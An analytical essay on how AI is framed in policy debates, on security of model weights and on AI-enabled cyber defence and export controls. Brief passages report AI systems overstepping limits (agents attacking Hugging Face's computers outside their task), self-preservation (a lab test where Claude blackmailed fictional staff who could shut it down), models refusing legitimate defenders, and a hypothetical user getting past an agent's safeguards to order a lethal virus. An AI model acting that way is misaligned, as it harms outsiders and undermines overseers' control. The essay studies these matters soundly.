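Anthropic argues that only some of what AI produces is like a weapon. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked its co-founder Jack Clark why a private firm may build something it compares to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave the factory. Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, to test its models for knowledge of nuclear weapons and to keep that knowledge from spreading.

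This works for knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Few customers need help with warhead design, so removing it loses almost no business. It is harder with software flaws, because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang want the same list. Clark's answer is also in tension with Amodei's remark about chips. If AI is a factory, selling chips to China is like selling it machine tools, some of which will make weapons. That may be a good reason to refuse the sale, but the case is less obvious than the case for refusing to sell a bomb.

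Other critics of the nuclear comparison focus on enforcement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to spot when they cross a border, whereas a model is digital. This argument is about what controls can achieve rather than how dangerous AI is, since the world would be in more danger if AI were as deadly as a nuclear weapon and also easier to copy.

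### Noah Smith's angry teenager

The economics blogger Noah Smith accepts Ben Thompson's conclusion and extends it to ordinary users. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* starts from the idea that a state must have a monopoly on force. An American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a developer that controls superintelligence would in effect rule the world, and Smith, who is a friend of Amodei, thinks no government would allow that.

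Smith's argument about users doesn't require superintelligence. A chatbot can only explain how to do something terrible, while an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. Smith imagines a teenager called Eric who gets past an agent's safeguards and tells it to have a laboratory make a lethal virus and post him a sample. Anyone with a credit card can use an agent, and even if the example of Eric is extreme, Smith thinks agents will soon be more dangerous than guns, which governments regulate.

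Smith considers the obvious objection that the public may own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd with one, because the economy depends on them. He suspects that the real reason AI agents are unrestricted is that nobody has yet used one for a major attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

Cars are a better model than he acknowledges. Drivers need licences, vehicles need number plates, and most places require insurance, so governments can regulate a dangerous machine without banning it. His two arguments also need different remedies. A government takeover of Anthropic wouldn't stop Eric from using someone else's agent, and the developers would still own the superintelligence if every user needed a licence.

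Eric's attack could also be stopped at the laboratory, which has to agree to make the virus. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend better screening of orders like his. Screening would also catch people who planned an attack without AI, but not an attacker who has his own laboratory.

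### Are tools neutral?

People who call AI a tool can be making at least three claims. The oldest is that tools are neutral, so responsibility lies with whoever uses them. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who says the creator of a model can't prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator can't. Howard would regulate AI in hospitals, courts and power grids, where it can do the most harm. He argues that if developers were liable for everything users did, only big companies with legal departments could afford to build models.

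*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, even a pen, will never cause harm. It concludes that the only way to guarantee that a model won't is to stop people from using it directly and give them a restricted service instead. The people who run the service would still have full access, which would give them a great deal of power over everyone else.

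Developers can't prevent all misuse of AI, which is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but it doesn't show that they have no responsibility. A car maker, for example, has to fit working brakes even though it can't stop people from driving drunk.

Unlike a calculator, an AI model can refuse requests. Its developer decides which ones, and the Pentagon's proposal for "minimal refusal rates" shows that customers want a say in this. A model that refuses to plan an attack is a different product from one that helps, and the developer chose which to make. Defenders of neutrality can reply that refusals often don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving up a password. The criminal can ask a model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows that it isn't for an advertising campaign.

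The idea that AI is a neutral tool fits worst when a system does something its user never asked for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers although this had nothing to do with their task. Smith cites a laboratory test, described in an essay by Amodei, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Other developers' models often did the same. The law could still hold users liable for what their agents do, much as it can hold owners liable when a dog bites someone, but that kind of rule is for things that act on their own, which a simple tool like a pen does not.

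Patel argues that even a perfectly obedient model would help the government most, because AI adds to the authority people already have and the government already has the police and the army. He recalls that East German border guards refused to fire on the crowds in 1989, and that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false and broke protocol by not reporting it. Soldiers who always obeyed would have been more like tools, and more dangerous. Patel doesn't claim to know who should decide when a model may disobey.

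### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) instead describes AI as a tool that people can and should control. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. A few months later, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

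They expect slow change mainly because, once a better model exists, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then organisations have to buy it and reorganise their work around it. A hospital might have access to an excellent diagnostic model for years before it changes its procedures, staff training and insurance. Each step has its own speed limit, and better AI doesn't remove most of those limits.

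The essay argues that, at least for accidents, nuclear power is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. A country that runs unsafe reactors mainly endangers its own people, who can object. There was never an arms race in nuclear power, and after accidents many countries turned against it. The same logic suggests that countries won't race to put unsafe AI into their own hospitals and power grids. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI, so people who quote it against the weapon framing are applying it to a case it doesn't cover.

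Slow adoption also does little to protect anyone from criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce before they attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their 2026 essay, saying that the danger of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. They are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity. For years, automated programs that anyone can download have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and defenders have made good use of them. But they also recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to AI.

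The 2025 essay discusses systems that act on their own, using the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never be put in charge of anything important. OpenAI's incident partly fits this account, because people noticed the failure and the damage was small. But the agents reached other companies' computers while a system was still grading their work, so a developer's own testing can endanger outsiders before any customer has adopted the product.

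By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organisations change will determine the pace of transformation. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by frontier agents.

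Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example if AI starts improving itself. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the speed limits directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. Readers who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 have little reason to be reassured by how long factories took to adopt electricity.

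### Building tools on purpose

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that developers should be building AI as a tool but are not. He agrees with the weapon framing that the current path is very dangerous. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be safe enough. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but can only drive, and AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. *Keep the Future Human* says that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until their makers can guarantee that they are secure. In a later interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements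 (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he adds liability, limits on access and international cooperation to the plan.

This version of the tool framing allows for refusals, since a driverless car that won't drive onto the pavement is still a tool. It also deals with autonomous action more directly than the other two, because under it, developers should not combine autonomy with the other properties.

Autonomy is easy to add afterwards, though. A program can give a chatbot a goal, carry out the commands it writes, show it the results and ask what to do next. If the model is capable enough, this loop turns it into an agent. A developer can refuse to sell the loop, but if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can write one. Customers also want agents, so a developer that sold only tools would probably lose business unless its competitors had to do the same.

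The definition also misses some of the uses that worry people most. A drone that chooses and kills its own targets is autonomous and intelligent but not general, so Aguirre's three properties alone wouldn't rule it out. They would rule out a highly capable general agent, even one used only to schedule meetings. His test is meant to prevent people from losing control of AI, and other rules are needed to stop people from using AI to hurt each other.

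### One model, three decisions

Suppose an American developer trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals, and that freely downloadable models will catch up in six months. The government has to decide whether to let China buy the chips such models need. The developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, and whether it may refuse to let the Pentagon use the model in ways the developer objects to. The table shows what each position seems to imply, though not everyone who holds a position would accept every answer.

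| Decision | Weapon | Neutral tool | Normal technology | Tools by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China the chips? | No | Yes | Open to debate, since controls buy little time | Only with checks on what the buyer trains |
| Publish the weights? | No | Yes | Usually, while strengthening defences | Not if others could easily turn the model into a general agent |
| May the developer refuse a military use? | No, the state decides | Yes, but it has little reason to | Yes | Yes, especially if people would lose control |

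Ben Thompson argues from the weapon framing that the United States should sell advanced AI chips to China, although the framing seems to support a ban. Most of these chips come from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, and China has a reason to leave its factories alone as long as it can buy them. If AI is as decisive as nuclear weapons and the United States cuts China off, China's best move might be to destroy the factories so that nobody has the chips. Whether to sell then depends on which is more dangerous, a China that has the chips or one that is desperate because it can't get them, and the comparison with nuclear weapons can't settle that.

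The six months matter most to the question of publishing the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if secrecy gains only a few months, governments should use that time to help defenders prepare. Trying to keep the model secret permanently would mean restricting downloadable models, then paid access to capable ones, and perhaps researchers' travel. Toner, a former OpenAI director, thinks a serious attempt would be ineffective and bad for freedom (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*).

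The US government has treated software as a weapon before. In the 1990s it put export controls on encryption and investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing encryption software. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking. But encryption mainly protects information, while a model that breaks into computers is also useful for attack. Keeping such a model secret for six months might help a lot if hospitals use the time to repair their systems, but would otherwise achieve almost nothing.

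The weapon and neutral-tool framings can both be used against a developer that refuses a military use. The Pentagon's remark that a company selling fighter jets doesn't approve their missions is a neutral-tool argument, although its example is a weapon. On this argument, the maker supplies the product and the user is responsible for what happens. Thompson also argues against the developer, but uses the weapon framing, treating AI as too powerful for anyone but the state. The normal-technology view favours the developer, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite Anthropic's designation as a worrying example of government control over what companies may build.

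Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes an argument that depends on neither framing. Thompson quotes him as saying that applying words like "autonomous" and "defensive" takes judgment, and that elected leaders should make those judgments. Wiblin answers that democracies let people decline work they object to, and cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military uses as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Luckey's point is a fair reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to ruin the one it had.

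### Who changes framing

Thompson treats AI as a nuclear weapon when he discusses Anthropic's refusal, but he also supports open models because he thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, which few people would say about nuclear weapons. He can reply that he was only following Amodei's premise to its conclusion. That makes his essay a good criticism of Amodei, but it gives anyone who doesn't share the premise a weaker reason to side with the government.

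Amodei compares chips to nuclear weapons when the buyer would be China, while his company sells Claude to businesses as a product with terms of service. He wants limits in both cases, so his position is less contradictory than it looks. Anthropic has also asked for regulation. In a passage Patel quotes, it suggests that the most advanced models may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance. Patel finds this naive and fears that officials could use a vague term like "catastrophic risk" to ban any model that refused their orders.

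Andreessen Horowitz has also changed framing. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen fought California's AI safety bill, and its website later carried Torenberg's story about a private atomic bomb. Torenberg writes for himself, so this doesn't prove the firm changed its mind. Andreessen accused the other side of switching, saying that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Smith remarks that the converse is also true. Wiblin, who has long called for more oversight, replies that someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

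The Trump administration moved to allow the chip sales in January and announced Anthropic's designation in February, so it treated the hardware as an export product and an American supplier's contract terms as a threat to national security. In September, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks such language misdirects public concern and distorts policy. Here the policy doesn't follow from the language, because a government that believed one country would win everything would have little reason to sell chips to its main rival.

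## Security spending: protecting models and equipping defenders

A company that compares AI to nuclear weapons should presumably guard its own models well. Developers also say that AI can make everyone else safer by finding software flaws before criminals do. Acting on either claim costs money, so developers' security spending is some evidence of how seriously they take these claims.

The two kinds of spending have different incentives. Strong protection for model weights is expensive, slows researchers down and is invisible to customers. Giving a water company an AI model that finds flaws in its systems may also protect the public, and the company could become a paying customer.

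### Five levels of protection

Most discussion of weight security uses the five levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the paper.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
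| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Good practice everywhere, and monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, and two independent layers of security |
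| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Specialised hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks, and eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few it considers most important. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably include stealing the weights among those few, so anyone who believes the stronger version of the race narrative should want SL5. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,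 published in 2026, gives a first version of detailed requirements but doesn't show that anyone has met them.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

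A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. But no one can learn how to build the next model from the weights alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to that know-how, which is harder to contain because an employee can sometimes give it away in a brief conversation. Even a developer whose weights are never stolen could therefore lose its lead if its know-how leaks.

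### What developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) in 2026, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. The companies have published little that would let outsiders check this. Google DeepMind has said it meets SL2. Since May 2025, Anthropic's standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders. Because SL3 covers insiders, meeting Anthropic's standard doesn't guarantee SL3, though the company may do more than the standard requires.

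Plans for preventing theft by states are vague. Under the policy Anthropic used before February 2026, its next security standard was meant to stop states from stealing its models by the time AI dramatically sped up AI research. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that no other company had stated this aim, but doubts that Anthropic was on track to achieve it. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. A dramatic speedup in AI research may be close, given Amodei's warning in September 2026 about AI's growing ability to build its successors.

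Anthropic also had two security lapses in the spring of 2026. A draft announcement of its Mythos model leaked because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April, on the day the company released the model to selected partners, in which an unauthorised group reached the model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Neither incident is known to have involved copying the weights. But SL2 measures include checking suppliers' security and training staff to avoid configuration errors, so failures like these can happen without an attack by a superpower.

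METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies covered the security of model weights in 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that such policies have "weak teeth", partly because some lack genuinely independent audits.

### Why a company stops too soon

In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team blames weak protection partly on an "incentive problem". A developer pays the whole cost of protecting its weights, but other people bear much of the loss if someone steals them.

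As an example with invented figures, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $45 billion through cyberattacks and other harm. The developer can buy basic protection and then add strong protection.

| Invented example | Cost per year | Yearly chance of theft | Average yearly saving for the company | Average yearly saving for everyone, including the company |
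|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | $0.2 billion | Falls from 30% to 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Strong protection | $1 billion | Falls from 10% to 2% | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |

The company buys the basic protection because it saves the company five times what it costs. It turns down the strong protection, which would cost it $1 billion and save it $0.4 billion, even though society would gain a net $3 billion. In this example the company bears a tenth of the total loss. It would have to bear at least a quarter for the strong protection to pay for itself.

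A developer's commercial incentive to prevent theft also depends on who the thief is. A criminal gang might hurt the company directly by blackmailing it or selling the model to its customers' enemies. A Chinese intelligence service that used Claude's weights for military planning would take few of Anthropic's American customers. A purely commercial developer would therefore defend itself well against criminals and less well against states, which is roughly what SL3 means. Being at SL3 in 2026 is weak evidence of motive, though, because a company that cared only about the public might be there too. RAND warned that some of the work needed for SL5 could take years.

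Customers do little to correct the problem. A bank that uses an AI model cares whether the developer leaks the bank's data, but it has less reason to care about stolen weights, because its copy of the model would still work as well as before.

A developer with a sincere mission would count other people's losses as well as its own, and would buy the strong protection in the example. We could check this against what each developer spends on protecting its weights, but developers don't generally publish those figures.

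### Two kinds of rivalry

Comparing frontier models to weapons is a good argument for spending more on their security. Nobody thinks a company that makes nuclear warheads should protect them only as far as is profitable. RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. The race narrative also supports more spending, since a country can lose its lead overnight if a rival copies its best model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND work that defined SL5, makes a national security case for a rapid American effort to reach that level.

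Protecting models takes time, which gives developers racing against rivals a reason to resent the delay. RAND expected SL4 to require much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Each experiment may take a little longer if researchers can use the weights only through a restricted interface.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that strong protection slows an American developer by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that the developer is six months ahead of China. If China stole the weights, that lead would disappear. If the aim is to keep the lead, the protection is worth the slowdown as long as it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, which it might do against a good spy agency.

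If the same developer is only two months ahead of an American competitor that doesn't slow down, the competitor catches up in 20 months, whether or not China steals anything. Competition with China then gives the developer a reason to adopt the protection, but competition at home gives it a reason not to. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove most of this conflict, because they would all slow down together. A company that cites competition with China to demand faster data centre permits but opposes a common security rule is probably more worried about its American competitors than about China.

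### Attack, defence and timing

Even perfect security for one model's weights doesn't protect a hospital from a hacker who uses a different model. Whether AI makes the hospital safer depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

AI could give either attackers or defenders the advantage in software security. Defenders have to worry about every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. But they can search the code before releasing it, and a single fix protects every user who installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, a good enough AI model could eventually help defenders remove all but a few.

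*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems right, because defenders have more to lose from a mistake. A criminal whose AI agent fails to break into one hospital can try another, but if a hospital's own agent falsely detects an attack on the intensive care unit and disconnects the unit, patients could die.

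One response is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology permanently, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants faster progress on defences such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and he doesn't want a small group to control them.

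An air filter is an ideal defensive technology because it stops viruses and nobody can use it to spread them. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Its developer can't build one that helps only defenders, but can choose who gets the model first.

The protective technologies in Buterin's proposal may also attract too little investment, for much the same reason that weight security does. Someone who buys an air filter for an office protects visitors as well as staff, but the visitors don't pay for it.

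### Mythos and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic put defenders first in April 2026. Instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public, it gave the model to a group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Platformer lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among them. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. (Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

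Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Far fewer flaws had reached each later stage:

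| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported it | 6,202 |
| Experts checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 suspected flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly. The human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws was a bigger problem than accuracy. Only about 9% of the suspected flaws that experts checked were not real, but a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

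The number of repairs is low partly because the update came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that nobody announced. Businesses were much faster. Customers of a new product called Claude Security used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

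If repairs are the bottleneck, Anthropic's split between credits and cash donations is not ideal. The credits are worth up to 25 times as much. They pay for finding flaws and can help with drafting repairs, but a volunteer still has to review each repair to make sure it doesn't break anything. Another $10 million for maintainers' time might protect more people than another $10 million of credits. Anthropic has also agreed to support a project that helps maintainers deal with the reports.

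The value of the head start depends on how soon attackers could get a similar model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in cyber tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* includes those results in a chart that ends in May 2026, so Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted weeks. Downloadable models matter more for criminals because nobody can cut off access to them. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute later measured a smaller gap but warned that its result might not hold for models like Mythos Preview.

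Fear of China also became an argument for helping defenders. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year. It concludes that the United States must repair its defences quickly. This is a more constructive use of the race narrative than most, because securing a water system, for example, doesn't threaten China.

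Project Glasswing fits differential development well but d/acc less well. Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and it started with some of the world's richest companies. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but the hospital couldn't use Mythos Preview to check software it had written itself.

### OpenAI's schemes

OpenAI gave access to a broader range of defenders. In February 2026 it launched *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which relaxes some restrictions for vetted users, and offered $10 million in credits to teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. Vetting helps because a model that refuses to discuss software flaws is useless to the people who repair them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into such refusals. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version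 of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused less often.

Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a more powerful model, Astra, because its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Delaying a flagship model costs money, so this is better evidence of concern for safety than a grant programme would be. But the delay ended in November, when OpenAI launched an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical.

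OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised the biggest sum in September, $1 billion over six months for subsidised access, training and technical support. Priority goes to organisations such as water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to defend themselves. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits and help to American states and utilities after attacks on water systems.

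OpenAI says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use its wider programme, Daybreak. It has published far less than Anthropic about how many flaws defenders have found or fixed, so outsiders can judge how widely the programme is used but not how well it works.

### How long good practice will be enough

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* showed how quickly the threat was growing. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute had left a weak point for models to find in its earlier simulations. This time it left none, followed many recommended security practices and had the NCSC review the design.

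OpenAI's newest models broke in anyway, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the most any model had done was break into a small, weakly defended network. The institute has repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress. It tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year, according to Help Net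 Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Later models exceeded the trend in the February estimate.

The December test doesn't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a company, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside test, found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. The same model later solved Zero Energy, so the results probably differ because of the targets or the test conditions.

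Switching off the safeguards makes the test less relevant to ordinary use but more relevant to theft, because a foreign state that stole GPT-6.2 Astra would have a model closer to the one the institute tested than to the one OpenAI sells. As these models get better at breaking into networks, a theft would do more harm to outsiders, widening the gap between the developer's own losses and the total harm.

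The NCSC's account of real attacks is more reassuring. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

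These findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. The criminals the NCSC observed mostly used cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access, while the institute tested the best model in the world. Good practice is enough against the tools criminals have now, but it may not be once they have the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra. That could take less than a year if downloadable models stay as close to the frontier as they were in 2025. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published on the same day as the institute's results, told organisations to reassess their risks.

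Defenders had made some use of their time. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in one month that autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

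Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, points to the profit motive in energy, water and transport companies, which save money by connecting everything to a network but are also among the companies most exposed to sabotage. Their incentives resemble an AI developer's. A water company that spends less on security keeps the savings, while its customers bear much of the loss when the water supply fails. Free AI tools make better security cheaper, but they don't give the company a reason to pay for staff to use them.

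### Public protection or a sales channel?

OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, and the company wants defenders to use it all within six months. That is about 4% of OpenAI's revenue over six months, at an annualised rate of about $50 billion. The real cost to OpenAI is probably lower, because running a model usually costs a developer less than it charges, and many small utilities would never have paid full price.

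There are other signs of commercial interest. Businesses apply for access through OpenAI's sales channels, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*. OpenAI also invites security companies, on a page recruiting them as partners, to combine its models with their own "products, expertise, and customer relationships". By September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use these models.

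Anthropic's programme also has a commercial side. Once their credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also launched Claude Security for business customers while publicity about Mythos was making the need for it clear. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the danger it warns about, because it sells the remedy, and it also makes models that attackers could use.

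The protection is still real. When Mozilla fixes flaws in Firefox, all its users benefit, including those who have never paid Anthropic. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for a time, saying that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. A company that wanted only revenue could have released the model and sold the fixes too.

Both programmes therefore protect the public and bring in customers. The commercial motive probably affects what kind of help companies offer more than whether they offer any. Credits keep a utility on one developer's models, whereas cash would let it hire an engineer or buy a competitor's product. Finding thousands of flaws makes a good demonstration, while paying a volunteer to repair them is slow and wins few customers. Help was scarcest for repairs in May 2026, so the commercially attractive choice here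 differs slightly from the most protective one.

The term "defender" also covers defence organisations and law enforcement, which are among OpenAI's approved users. OpenAI's rules forbid destructive or unauthorised testing, but an army that finds a flaw in widely used software has a reason to keep it secret for its own attacks, whereas a water company would want it repaired. If an approved user keeps a flaw secret for that purpose, a programme for defenders has served military demand.

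OpenAI's six months end in March 2027. By then, some utilities will have built their security routines around its models, and many of them will still be unable to pay the normal price. A company that saw the programme mainly as marketing would keep the customers who can pay and drop the rest.

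## What governments chose, and which framing they used

Governments can act on a framing in ways that companies can't, by forbidding a sale, requiring a test or overriding another government's law. Since 2022 American officials have often treated AI chips almost as weapons, and AI models mostly as products of an industry that needs room to grow. They have cited competition with China as a reason for both approaches.

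### Chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department's reason was mainly military. It said China could use the chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

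The controls hurt American companies. Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that new licensing rules could cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter. It responded by designing chips just slow enough to export legally. When the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, it designed another, the H20.

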